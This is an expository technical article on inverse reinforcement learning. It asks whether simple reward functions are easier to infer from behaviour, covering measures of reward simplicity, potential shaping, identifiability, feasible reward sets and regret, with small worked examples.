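# Are simple reward functions easy to learn? Simplicity and learnability in inverse reinforcement learning

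## Reward functions, behaviour and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the behaviour of an agent, such as a driver, an animal or a robot, to infer what it is trying to achieve. The result is a reward function, which gives a number to each situation the agent can be in, or to each combination of situation and action, with higher numbers for what the agent wants more. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer supplies the reward function, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

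Stuart Russell raised the inverse question in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave it the mathematical form that the field still uses. Rudolf Kalman had already posed and solved a one-dimensional version in control theory in 1964, and economists have estimated people's preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the economic and machine-learning work and conclude that the two fields arrived at very similar mathematics despite their separate origins.

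### States, actions and values

Both fields use a model called the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. A transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, which depends only on the current state and action. The reward function $R$ gives the agent's reward at each step. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, or a probability for each action.

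A building has three rooms in a row, A, B and C, with a door between B and C. At each step, a person earns the reward of the room she is in, then either stays there or moves to an adjoining room. An observer watches her while the door is shut. She starts in A, moves to B and stays there. The observer wants to know the rewards $R(A)$, $R(B)$ and $R(C)$.

To see how reward produces behaviour, suppose that a step in A earns 0, a step in B earns 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. We can leave C's reward unspecified for now because no action leads to C, so its reward doesn't enter the sums below. The value of a state, $V^*(s)$, is the discounted reward that the best policy collects from that state onwards. Staying in B forever yields $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, so $V^*(B) = 10$. From A, the best policy earns 0 for one step and then moves to B, so $V^*(A) = 0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$.

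It helps to have a value for each action as well. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ now and acting as well as possible afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

This is the Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman. In room A, going to B is worth 9 and staying is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. In room B, staying is worth 10 and going back to A is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. In both rooms, the better action is worth 0.9 more than the other.

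### Two models of the demonstrator

Inferring a reward function from behaviour requires an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour. This assumption is the planner, a map from reward functions to policies. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, use the planner to define the IRL problem as inferring $R$ from a policy generated from $R$.

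The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator is optimal and in every state takes an action with the highest $Q^*$. With the numbers above, she would move from A to B and stay there, as the observer saw. IRL under this assumption looks for rewards that make the observed actions optimal. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) formalises this condition and imposes it only on a chosen set of states. In the three-room case, that set would be A and B, since nobody has seen what the demonstrator does in C.

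The optimal planner model does not allow for mistakes. Suppose that the demonstrator, having reached B, once wanders back to A and then returns to B for good. If she is optimal, wandering back and staying put must have been equally good, and a little algebra shows that this can only happen when $R(A) = R(B)$. One stray step in a thousand would force the observer to conclude that she does not care which room she is in. Rawat and Rust describe the same difficulty in economic data, where different people in the same observed state routinely make different choices, which a model with a single best action per state cannot explain.

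The second standard planner deals with this by making the demonstrator noisily rational. She picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\{\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\}}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably she acts on her values. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows her behaviour approaches that of the optimal planner. When the two actions differ in value by 0.9, she has a 71% chance of taking the better one at each step if $\beta = 1$, and a 99% chance if $\beta = 5$. This rule is also known as Boltzmann rationality or softmax choice.

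Under this planner the observer can compare reward functions by the probability each gives to the observed sequence of actions, which is the product of the probabilities of the single steps. With $\beta = 5$ and a record of five actions, one move from A to B and four decisions to stay, the probability is about 0.95 if B earns 1 and A earns 0. It falls to about 0.03 if the two rooms earn the same, since both actions are then equally likely at every step, and to below one in a billion if A earns 1 and B earns 0. Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, multiplies such probabilities by a prior, the weight each reward function had before any data came in, to obtain the probability of each reward function given the behaviour. A stray step back to A is now mild evidence against a preference for B and no longer rules it out.

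Later work uses a close variant of this formula at least as often. In the version above, the demonstrator may make a mistake now, but $Q^*$ values each action as if she will act optimally afterwards. Maximum causal entropy IRL, due to Brian Ziebart and colleagues, keeps the exponential form but replaces $Q^*$ with a "soft" value that takes her future randomness into account. Rawat and Rust point out that the first version treats inconsistent choices as errors, while the second assumes that the agent benefits from varying her choices. Economists derive the soft formula from models in which the agent chooses perfectly, but partly for reasons the observer cannot see. Skalse and Abate treat the optimal, noisily rational and maximum causal entropy planners as the three standard models, and regard all three as very simple compared with real people, whose biases are a separate problem.

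### Demonstrations and comparisons

So far the evidence has been a demonstration, a record of someone doing the task. The observer may know the demonstrator's whole policy or only a finite set of trajectories, where a trajectory is a sequence of states and the actions taken in them. Ng and Russell gave two algorithms for the first case and a third for the second, which they called more realistic. The five-action record above is a trajectory that happens to cover every room the demonstrator could reach, but in a larger building a record like this would miss most rooms.

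Demonstrating a task can also be a lot of work compared with describing it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the example of someone who wants coffee every morning at eight. Saying so is much easier than making the coffee several days in a row while a robot watches.

The main alternative is pairwise comparison. A person looks at two short examples of behaviour, often video clips, and marks the one she prefers. A learning algorithm then fits a reward function that tends to score the preferred behaviour higher. The person need not be able to do the task herself, but she may have to make many comparisons. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives a figure of 750 comparisons for teaching a simulated cheetah to run forward.

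Comparisons need a behavioural model just as demonstrations do. The usual model adds up the reward in each clip and assumes that the person is more likely to choose the clip with the higher total. In the three-room building, two steps in B total 2 and two steps in A total 0, so the common logistic form of the model gives an 88% chance that she prefers the clip in B. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when this model is wrong and people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far the behaviour in it falls short of the best available. Suppose two one-step clips both begin in A, and the agent heads for B in one and stays in A in the other. Each clip earns 0, so the usual model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen, although most people would surely favour the one where the agent heads for B. The paper argues that if people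 judge by regret, an algorithm that assumes they judge by total reward learns approximately the optimal advantage, $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, instead of the reward. The optimal advantage measures how good an action is relative to the best one, and in the example it is −0.9 for staying in A.

Demonstrations and comparisons also differ in what they can cover. With the door shut, no demonstration can include a step in C, but a comparison can if somebody has a clip of C to show. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) brings both under one formalism, along with less obvious evidence such as a person pushing a robot away or switching it off. It treats the human as choosing, more or less rationally, from a set of options that depends on the kind of feedback.

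### Why researchers want the reward

If the aim is a machine that behaves like the demonstrator, inferring a reward may seem unnecessary, because one can fit the policy directly by training a model to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. This method, called behavioural cloning, does not assume that the demonstrator is pursuing a goal. A McGill University (2024) lecture lists among its notable successes the 1989 self-driving system ALVINN and a 1992 program that learned to fly in a flight simulator.

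One argument for inferring the reward is that people find the goals of some tasks hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of driving, where a good driver trades off several considerations but could not easily say at what rates. An inferred reward would make those rates explicit. The strongest argument, though, is that a reward remains useful when the environment changes. A policy fits the environment in which it was learned, and *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) holds that even slight changes to that environment are likely to make the policy unusable, whereas the reward still applies. If the door to C opens, a machine that follows the copied policy will still go from A to B and stay there, whatever lies beyond the door. A machine that has all three reward values can make a new plan, and will go through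 the door if a step in C earns 5.

An experiment by Justin Fu and colleagues, reported by Rawat and Rust, supports this. A simulated four-legged "ant" had to move after the experimenters disabled two of its legs. An ant trained by an imitation method that does not separate the reward from the environment failed completely. With a reward from a method designed to separate them, the ant developed a new, crawling gait. The proof behind the second method covers only deterministic environments and rewards that depend on the state alone, so the result is encouraging for a fairly narrow class of problems.

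Economists want the reward for a similar reason, since they are often asked about policies that no government has tried. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little over time for past data to show directly what a lower one would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues used Danish car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then computed how the same people would behave under other taxes. They estimate that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, bring in more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

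All these benefits depend on having the right reward, or one close enough to it. A reward that only reproduces the behaviour seen in the old environment may fail in the new one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of behavioural models, no amount of data from the old environment can rule this out.

### Short to state

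Ng and Russell also preferred the reward to the policy because "the reward function often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior." This is probably the source of the hope that simple rewards are easy to learn. If a building has ten thousand rooms and a person always heads for room 417, a table of her policy needs an entry for every room. Her reward fits on one line, which gives a point for each step in room 417 and nothing elsewhere. Anyone with a floor plan and a planning algorithm can regenerate the whole table from that line.

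The floor plan and the planner do a good deal of the work here, and the comparison leaves them out of the count. It also depends on the task. In the three-room building "go to B and stay" is as short as "a point for each step in B", and the McGill University lecture, which likewise asks whether the policy or the reward has the more succinct description, finds the advantage of the reward especially in tasks that call for planning. Nor do the rewards that researchers estimate in practice have to be small. What Rawat and Rust believe to be the largest published application of IRL, a model of the routes that Google Maps users prefer, has 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips. (That figure is the size of the fitted model; a shorter statement of what travellers want may exist.)

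Even where Ng and Russell's claim about parsimony holds, it only compares the lengths of two descriptions. That gives a reason to want the reward, but it doesn't show how hard the reward is to learn. A building's four-digit entry code is far shorter than a log of everyone who has entered, but a reader can't learn the code from the log. Similarly, "one point in B and nothing elsewhere" is a very short reward, but "one point in B, five in C and nothing in A" is hardly longer. With the door shut, both send the demonstrator to B and keep her there, so her behaviour can't show which reward she is following. Ng and Russell named this as a key issue in the same paper, since many rewards can fit the same behaviour.

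A designer who can write a goal in one line may still expect a machine to learn it from a modest amount of behaviour. That expectation is natural but vague, because "simple" and "learned" can each mean several things. "Simple" might mean short to write down in some language, built from few ingredients, or easy for a particular learning algorithm to represent. "Learned" might mean that the observer has the right number for C, or only that a machine acting on the inferred reward does well once the door is open. It might also include a limit on the data and computing time the observer may use. The open question is whether, on any reasonable pairing of these meanings, the simplicity of the true reward makes it easier to recover from behaviour, and if so, which step of the recovery becomes easier.

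## What makes a reward function simple

A designer who calls a reward simple usually means that she can state it in a few words. But word count is a poor measure of simplicity, because English has no fixed rule for which object a phrase refers to. Bertrand Russell published an example in 1908, which he credited to G. G. Berry: "the smallest integer not definable in less than eleven words". The phrase has ten words, so if it defines an integer, it contradicts itself. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, describe how Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin avoided this problem in the 1960s by replacing descriptions with computer programs, since a programming language determines what each program outputs.

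### Program length

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object $x$ in a language $L$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it:

$$K_L(x) = \min\{|p| : L(p) = x\}.$$

The object can be a reward function if the number of states is finite and we round the rewards to a fixed number of digits. One example is the reward of one point for each step in room 417 of the building with ten thousand rooms. A program that prints this reward function needs the room number, which takes 14 bits, and a few instructions for filling in the zeros. If every room has its own random reward, the shortest program is almost never much shorter than the full table of rewards.

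The result depends on the language, but only up to a constant. Suppose that some reward has a very short program in LISP and we want to write it in Python. We can always write a LISP interpreter in Python and put the LISP program after it, so

$$K_{\text{Python}}(x) \le K_{\text{LISP}}(x) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the interpreter and does not depend on $x$. The same argument works in the other direction. This is the invariance theorem, and *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), which uses the same two languages, adds that the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings.

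Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to disagree by hundreds of bits about the length of an object's shortest description. That hardly matters for the text of *War and Peace*, but a one-line reward may take fewer than a hundred bits in total. If two languages never differ by more than $c$ bits on any object, they are guaranteed to agree on which of two rewards is simpler only when the gap between the rewards exceeds $2c$ bits. With $c = 300$, the gap must exceed 600 bits, so the languages could easily rank rewards of 40 and 60 bits in opposite orders. A simplicity prior, which gives simpler hypotheses more weight, would then favour a different reward in each language.

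Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives an extreme example in which someone tosses a coin a million times, then builds a computer that prints the results when its program is "0". If the program starts with "1", the machine runs the rest of it as an ordinary computer would. The new machine can compute everything the ordinary one can, using programs one bit longer, but it can also print the million random bits from a one-bit program. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that one can likewise build a machine that gives any favoured reward and planner a short program. *LT^2C^2* (2013), which proposes a small language for measuring the complexity of short sequences, calls the choice of machine "a fundamental problem" for sequences of that length.

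Such a machine is obviously contrived, but "contrived" is hard to define mathematically. Müller tried to define it by giving less weight to computers that are hard to emulate on other computers. He proved that this method yields no valid weighting over the set of all computers, and argued that any other method would also fail, since one can always rename the objects that the programs describe. Armstrong and Mindermann require only that a few basic operations on planners and rewards take little code in the chosen language, and they leave it to intuition how little is enough. The choice of language is therefore an assumption about which goals are likely, made independently of the data.

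### Counting entries and features

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so people who estimate rewards tend to count something easier. The usual choice is the number of non-zero entries in the table,

$$\|R\|_0 = \#\{(s,a) : R(s,a) \neq 0\},$$

and a reward with few of them is sparse. If we list rewards by room, the room 417 reward has one non-zero entry. The count is awkward to use on data, because an estimated reward is seldom exactly zero anywhere and because the count jumps instead of changing gradually. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, therefore minimise the average of $|r|$ or of $\log(1+|r|)$. They treat sparsity as a sufficient condition for a reward to be easy to understand, and not a necessary one. A reward that pays 2 in one half of a building and 1 in the other has no zeros, but anyone can follow it.

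One can also count features, which are the ingredients of the reward. Write

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{k} w_k\, u_k(s,a)$$

and count the non-zero weights $w_k$. A driver's reward may differ on every metre of road and still have only three ingredients, such as speed, distance to the next car and position in the lane. Everything here depends on the list of features, since any reward whatever needs just one feature if that feature is the reward itself.

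*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) measures simplicity without a given list of features, in a setting where the reward changes over time. The rewards at each time step form the columns of a matrix $[r_0 \cdots r_{T-1}]$, whose rank is the smallest number of features that can produce all the columns with suitable weights. In one experiment, the reward for an agent in a 5×5 grid depends on a home square and a water square whose weights drift, so two features cover all fifty time steps. Because minimising rank is hard, the paper minimises the nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values) as an approximation. It also proposes counting the number of times the reward changes, $\#\{t : r_{t+1} \neq r_t\}$. Both measures capture only how much the reward varies over time, so a table of random numbers that never changes has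 rank one and zero changes.

### Reward machines and formulas

Some goals depend on what has already happened. If the task is to bring coffee to an office, the agent should be rewarded for reaching the office only when it has the coffee. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) handle this with a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and moves between them when certain events occur. A reward machine consists of a set of states $U$, a starting state $u_0$, a set of final states $F$, a rule $\delta_u$ that gives the next state from the current state and the latest events, and a rule $\delta_r$ that gives the reward function for each state. The coffee task needs two states besides the final ones. The agent gets no reward in the first, and picking up the coffee moves the machine to the second, where reaching the office gives a reward of 1 and ends the task.

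The natural measure of a reward machine's simplicity is the number of states in $U$. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes these machines as compact because each state encodes how far the agent has got towards the goal. But the measure ignores everything else. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a single state is enough for any reward that depends only on the current step. By this measure, random rewards for ten thousand rooms are therefore no more complex than one point for being in room 417. No reward machine can represent a reward that depends on an unlimited count of the agent's visits to a room, although a program that counts visits is very short.

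The length of a logical formula is a related measure. In the same office, the agent breaks a decoration if it steps on one, and the designer may want to reward the delivery only if every decoration is intact. The condition for rewarding the last move is then "office and not decoration", which has four symbols: two events, an "and" and a "not". Temporal logics add operators such as "eventually" and "always", which let a formula describe a whole history. Formula length, like program length, depends on which symbols the language provides, and the difference is sometimes enormous.

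### The parity reward

Suppose that a room has $n$ switches, and the reward is 1 when an even number of them are on and 0 otherwise. Write $x_i = 1$ if switch $i$ is on and $x_i = 0$ if it is off. Then

$$R(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \prod_{i=1}^{n} (-1)^{x_i}\Big),$$

because each switch that is on flips the sign of the product. In code this is one line, which adds up the switches and checks whether the total divides by two. An automaton that reads the switches in order needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and changes state whenever it meets a switch that is on. *Instruction sequence size complexity of parity* (2014) constructs short programs on this principle, with a single one-bit register for the parity of the switches read so far.

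Now suppose that all settings of the switches are equally likely, and an observer sees every switch except one. The hidden switch is as likely to be on as off, and exactly one of the two makes the total even. So the chance of a reward is one half, whatever the other switches show. With three switches, the settings that pay are 000, 110, 101 and 011. Of the four settings with the first switch on, two pay. Of the two settings with the first two switches on, 110 pays and 111 does not. Only the full set of switches carries any information about the reward. (If the switches are usually off, a single switch does say something.)

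*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) uses a version of parity in which only some of the switches matter. It observes that the data look like random noise until the learner finds the right group of switches, which makes parity a standard hard case for learning algorithms. Two parity rewards can also have nearly the same description but unrelated values. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* notes that different parity functions are uncorrelated when all settings are equally likely. For example, changing "switches 1 to 20" to "switches 1 to 19" gives a reward that agrees with the original on exactly half of the settings.

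The point in room 417 behaves quite differently. If we write the room numbers in binary, one wrong digit shows that the agent is in the wrong room, and each correct digit makes the reward more likely.

| Measure | A point in room 417 of 10,000 | An even number of 20 switches on |
|---|---|---|
| Program | about one line | about one line |
| Non-zero states | 1 of 10,000 | 524,288 of 1,048,576 |
| Rank over time | 1 | 1 |
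| Automaton states | 1, given a label for the room | 2, reading the switches in order |
| Formula written as an "or" of "ands" | 1 symbol, given the same label | 524,288 clauses of 20 terms each |
| Fewest digits or switches that carry information | 1 | 20 |

The formula for parity is long because it has to list every rewarded setting of the switches. Adding a symbol for "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two things is true, reduces the half-million clauses to a single line joining the twenty switches. The goal-cell reward, the point in room 417, is short under nearly every measure, even without the added symbol.

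Conversely, a reward can need a long description even when each switch contributes to it separately. If each of the 20 switches has its own random 32-bit weight, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the switches that are on, the description takes about 640 bits and almost never has a shorter version. *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models* (2026) uses parity and a random sum of this kind to show that the length of a rule and the number of variables that must act jointly are independent properties.

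### Potential shaping

A reward can also change from simple to complicated while the behaviour it calls for stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell showed how in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Pick any function $\Phi$ that gives a number, the potential, to each state. Then add to the reward for each move the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

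$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is potential shaping. Over a whole trajectory almost all the added terms cancel, since the potential that comes in at one step goes out again at the next:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The agent cannot change its starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the best policy stays the best, whatever the transition probabilities are. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that, for this to hold in tasks that end after finitely many steps, the potential must be zero in every final state. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other change of this general kind is guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the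 environment.

*Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) restates the result for action values as $Q'^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The value of every action in a state shifts by the same amount, so the differences between actions do not change, and a noisily rational demonstrator also behaves exactly as before.

Suppose an agent in a 10×10 grid gets a reward of 1 for each step in the top right corner and 0 elsewhere. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a potential equal to minus the number of moves to the corner, the shaped reward is $0.9 + 0.1d$ for a move towards the goal from distance $d$, and $0.1d$ for standing still away from the goal. Nearly every entry in the reward table is now non-zero. In the opposite corner, 18 moves away, standing still gives a reward of 1.8 per step, while staying at the goal gives only 1. A reader of this table could easily conclude that the designer wanted the agent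 to keep away from the goal. The best policy is still to walk to the goal, which from the opposite corner gives a discounted return of about 19.5, compared with 18 for standing still forever.

Jenner and Gleave ran a similar test on a 10×10 grid, with potentials that included the distance to the goal and a set of random numbers. They then searched for a further potential that made the result as sparse as possible, and recovered something close to the original single-square reward. The search was much less effective on rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons. These stayed noisy, which suggests that they contained real errors and were not merely shaped versions of the true reward.

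With a random potential, program length grows along with the number of non-zero entries, because the program must now contain the random numbers. So simplicity belongs to a particular way of writing a goal. The behaviour has no single level of simplicity of its own, as each optimal policy comes with endless equivalent rewards, some short and some very long. Jenner and Gleave's search suggests a way to repair the definition, which is to take the simplest member of the family:

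$$J_{\min}(r) = \min_{r' \sim r} J(r'),$$

where $J$ is the chosen measure and $r' \sim r$ means that shaping turns one reward into the other. This gives all shaped versions of a goal the same score, but somebody still has to choose $J$.

The simplest version of a reward function is not always the most useful. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that sparse rewards are often natural to specify but difficult to learn from, because an agent gets no feedback until it happens to reach the goal. Engineers add shaping for that reason. People may also add shaping unintentionally because, as Jenner and Gleave note, human feedback already tends to reward partial progress.

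### The designer's concepts

Of these measures, program length in a high-level language and the size of a reward machine with well-chosen labels probably come closest to what a designer means by simple. The coffee task is simple by both. Sparsity matches the designer's judgment when there is a single target but often fails to otherwise, and rank doesn't measure how complicated each feature is. One could instead count the parameters of a reward model, a neural network that outputs a reward, but few designers think in those terms.

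The two measures that fit best also give short descriptions in large part because they don't count the components those descriptions rely on. A reward machine needs a labelling function to detect when events such as "picked up coffee" have just happened. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' simulated office, the labelling function only has to look up a marked square. For a robot with a camera, it would be an entire vision system, but the reward machine for the coffee task would still have two states.

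Conditional Kolmogorov complexity makes this dependence explicit. $K(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ given $y$ as input. If $y$ is everything the designer knows about cups, offices and deliveries, then $K(R \mid y)$ may be a few dozen bits, and this is roughly what she is judging when she calls the reward simple. A learner that starts from raw pixels doesn't have $y$, so the relevant measure for it is $K(R)$, which can exceed $K(R \mid y)$ by about the length of a program for $y$.

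People are bad at noticing how large that extra part is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find effortless can be very hard to specify for a machine. They apply it to judgements about whether someone is acting rationally, but it surely also holds for words like "tidy" or "polite" in a reward. The missing concepts can also change which reward is simplest. If every demonstration ends with a full cup of coffee on the same white desk, "a dark circle near the middle of the image" fits the demonstrations as well as "a full cup of coffee" does, and it is much shorter in a language of pixels.

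## What it would mean for a reward function to be learnable

Any single reward function is trivially learnable, however complicated it is, because a program that always outputs that function will be right without looking at any data. A short program can do this for "one point in B and nothing elsewhere", and a longer one can do it for a table of ten thousand random numbers. Asking whether a simple reward is learnable therefore only makes sense once we say which other rewards the learner must tell it apart from.

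A useful definition of learnability requires a single learner to succeed for every reward in a class $\mathcal{R}$. The class could be every reward with a program shorter than 100 bits, or every reward that gives a point in exactly one room. If the definition only required that each reward have some learner that finds it, every reward would be learnable. The definition must also fix the source of the data, the environment and the standard of success.

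### Identifiability

Suppose that the observer has unlimited data and so knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. If $f$ is the planner, the class is identifiable when

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies R_1 \equiv R_2 \quad \text{for all } R_1, R_2 \in \mathcal{R}.$$

The sign $\equiv$ means that the two rewards are equivalent for the purpose at hand, for example because they have the same best policies.

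A noisily rational demonstrator is in the three-room building with the door shut, and the class contains three rewards, each of which gives one point in a different room. If the point is in A she favours A, and if it is in B she favours B. If it is in C, which she cannot reach, she has no reason to favour either room and wanders at random. The three behaviours differ, so the class is identifiable, and the observer can even learn that the point is in C, which nobody has entered. If we add "one point in B and five in C", the class is no longer identifiable, because this reward produces the same behaviour as "one point in B". The addition doesn't change the length of the reward for B, only the set of alternatives the observer has to distinguish it from.

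*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse's doctoral thesis, analyzes the case where the class contains all rewards. Under the noisily rational and maximum causal entropy planners, unlimited data from an environment determine how the true reward ranks every policy in that environment. Under the optimal planner, the data determine the best policies if the demonstrator shows every best action in each state, but they seldom determine how the reward ranks the other policies.

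The thesis proves that no rule for choosing among the rewards that fit, such as "take the simplest", can make an unidentifiable class identifiable. If two non-equivalent rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ produce the same behaviour, the learner gives the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them. Such a rule helps identify the reward only if the designer has grounds for removing some rewards from the class. When being nearly right is enough, however, a rule that picks a reward in the middle of the candidates can halve the worst error.

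### The feasible reward set

An observer who cannot single out one reward can still report all the candidates. The feasible reward set contains every reward in the class that fits the observed behaviour under a given planner. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this set for the optimal planner and rewards between −1 and 1. If the demonstrator in the three-room building goes to B and stays there, the set is

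$$\{(R(A), R(B), R(C)) \in [-1,1]^3 : R(B) \ge R(A)\},$$

which is half of a cube. It includes the all-zero reward, under which every policy is optimal.

For a task that lasts $H$ steps, a reward is feasible exactly when one can write it, at each step $h$, as

$$r_h(s,a) = -A_h(s,a)\,\mathbb{1}\{\pi_h(a \mid s) = 0\} + V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} p_h(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}(s'),$$

with any $A_h \ge 0$ and any $V_h$ that is zero after the last step. The first term is a penalty, of any size, on actions that the demonstrator never takes. The other two are potential shaping without discounting, with potential $-V$ and an average over next states. So every feasible reward is a shaped version of "don't do what she never did".

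With finite data, the observer has only an estimate $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$ of the true set $\mathcal{F}$. Metelli and colleagues ask that the estimate be probably approximately correct (PAC):

$$\Pr\big(\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{F}, \hat{\mathcal{F}}) \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the Hausdorff distance, which is at most $\varepsilon$ when every reward in either set has a counterpart in the other that differs by no more than $\varepsilon$ in any entry. The learner may query any state and action at any step, and each query returns where the action leads and what the demonstrator would do.

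Other work changes the source of the data. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) uses two fixed datasets, one from the demonstrator and one from another policy, and bounds the feasible set between a smaller set and a larger one. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), each query returns an action from several demonstrators. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) discusses what an efficient algorithm for estimating the set would be when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) replaces estimating the whole set with checking whether a given reward comes within some threshold of explaining the behaviour. This check is practical in much larger environments, but it doesn't make the true reward any more identifiable.

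Shrinking the class of rewards can never harm identifiability, but Metelli and colleagues show that it can make the feasible set harder to estimate, because a small sampling error can change the set a lot. Suppose rewards depend only on the state, and the demonstrator's action is slightly more likely than the alternative to lead to state $s_+$ and slightly less likely to lead to $s_-$. Her choice implies that $s_+$ is at least as good as $s_-$. If a sampling error makes her action look slightly less likely to reach $s_+$, the observer draws the opposite conclusion. However small the error, the estimated set is at least 1 away from the true one, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the unrestricted class, a tiny bonus for the action itself would compensate for the error. Metelli and colleagues find similar jumps for rewards that stay the same over time and for rewards under which the best action beats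 the others by a fixed margin.

### Regret at home and elsewhere

A designer who plans to give the reward to a machine may care more about the machine's behavior than about the reward itself. The regret of a policy is the value it loses compared with the best policy under the true reward. Low regret in the training environment means that, for every reward in the class, the learner's policy has regret at most $\varepsilon$ in that environment with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Low regret in new environments means that the same holds for every environment in some set $\mathcal{M}$, even though the data come only from the training environment.

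With the door shut, a machine that stays in B has no regret, whatever the reward in C. If the door opens while the machine is in B, staying there loses 36 if the reward in C is 5, and moving to C permanently loses 9 if the reward in C is 0. No policy, even a randomised one, keeps both losses below 7.2. More demonstrations with the door shut would not help.

Low regret can also be easier to achieve than identification. With the door open, any value of C above 1 leads to the same best plan, so the machine can find that plan without knowing the exact number. Now suppose that B's reward is only 0.01 higher than A's. With $\beta = 1$, the demonstrator chooses B about 50.2% of the time. Unlimited data would reveal her preference, but no fixed amount of data is enough for every possible gap, because the gap could always be smaller. Settling in the wrong room, however, reduces the total reward by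 only 0.09.

Even perfect knowledge of the feasible set doesn't ensure low regret, because a machine could pick the all-zero reward from it and stay in A forever. Metelli and colleagues prove that an accurate estimate of the set also gives a guarantee on regret, with an error that grows in proportion to the length of the task. But this guarantee only pairs each reward in the true set with some reward in the estimated one. They leave open how it relates to the single reward that an algorithm selects.

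### Distances that track regret

A designer who wants to know whether a learned reward is close enough to the true one needs a way to measure the gap. Comparing the two tables entry by entry works badly, because shaping can change every entry and leave the behaviour alone. Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed a better measure in 2021, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). As Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) explain in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, EPIC first removes any shaping by replacing $R$ with

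$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are random states and actions from a distribution that the user chooses. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two results and turns it into a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. This is 0 when the results match up to scale and a constant, and 1 when they are exact opposites.

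For a reward that depends only on the current room, $C(R)$ is $\gamma$ times the difference between the destination's reward and the average reward. In the three-room building, "one point in B" and "one point in B, five in C" are about 0.81 apart if all three rooms count equally. If only A and B count, the distance is 0, so the user's choice of distribution decides whether room C matters. EPIC also needs the rewards of most transitions, including impossible ones. Nyanhongo and colleagues give the example of a 10×10 grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions. An agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. They propose a variant with extra averaging terms that works better when data are sparse.

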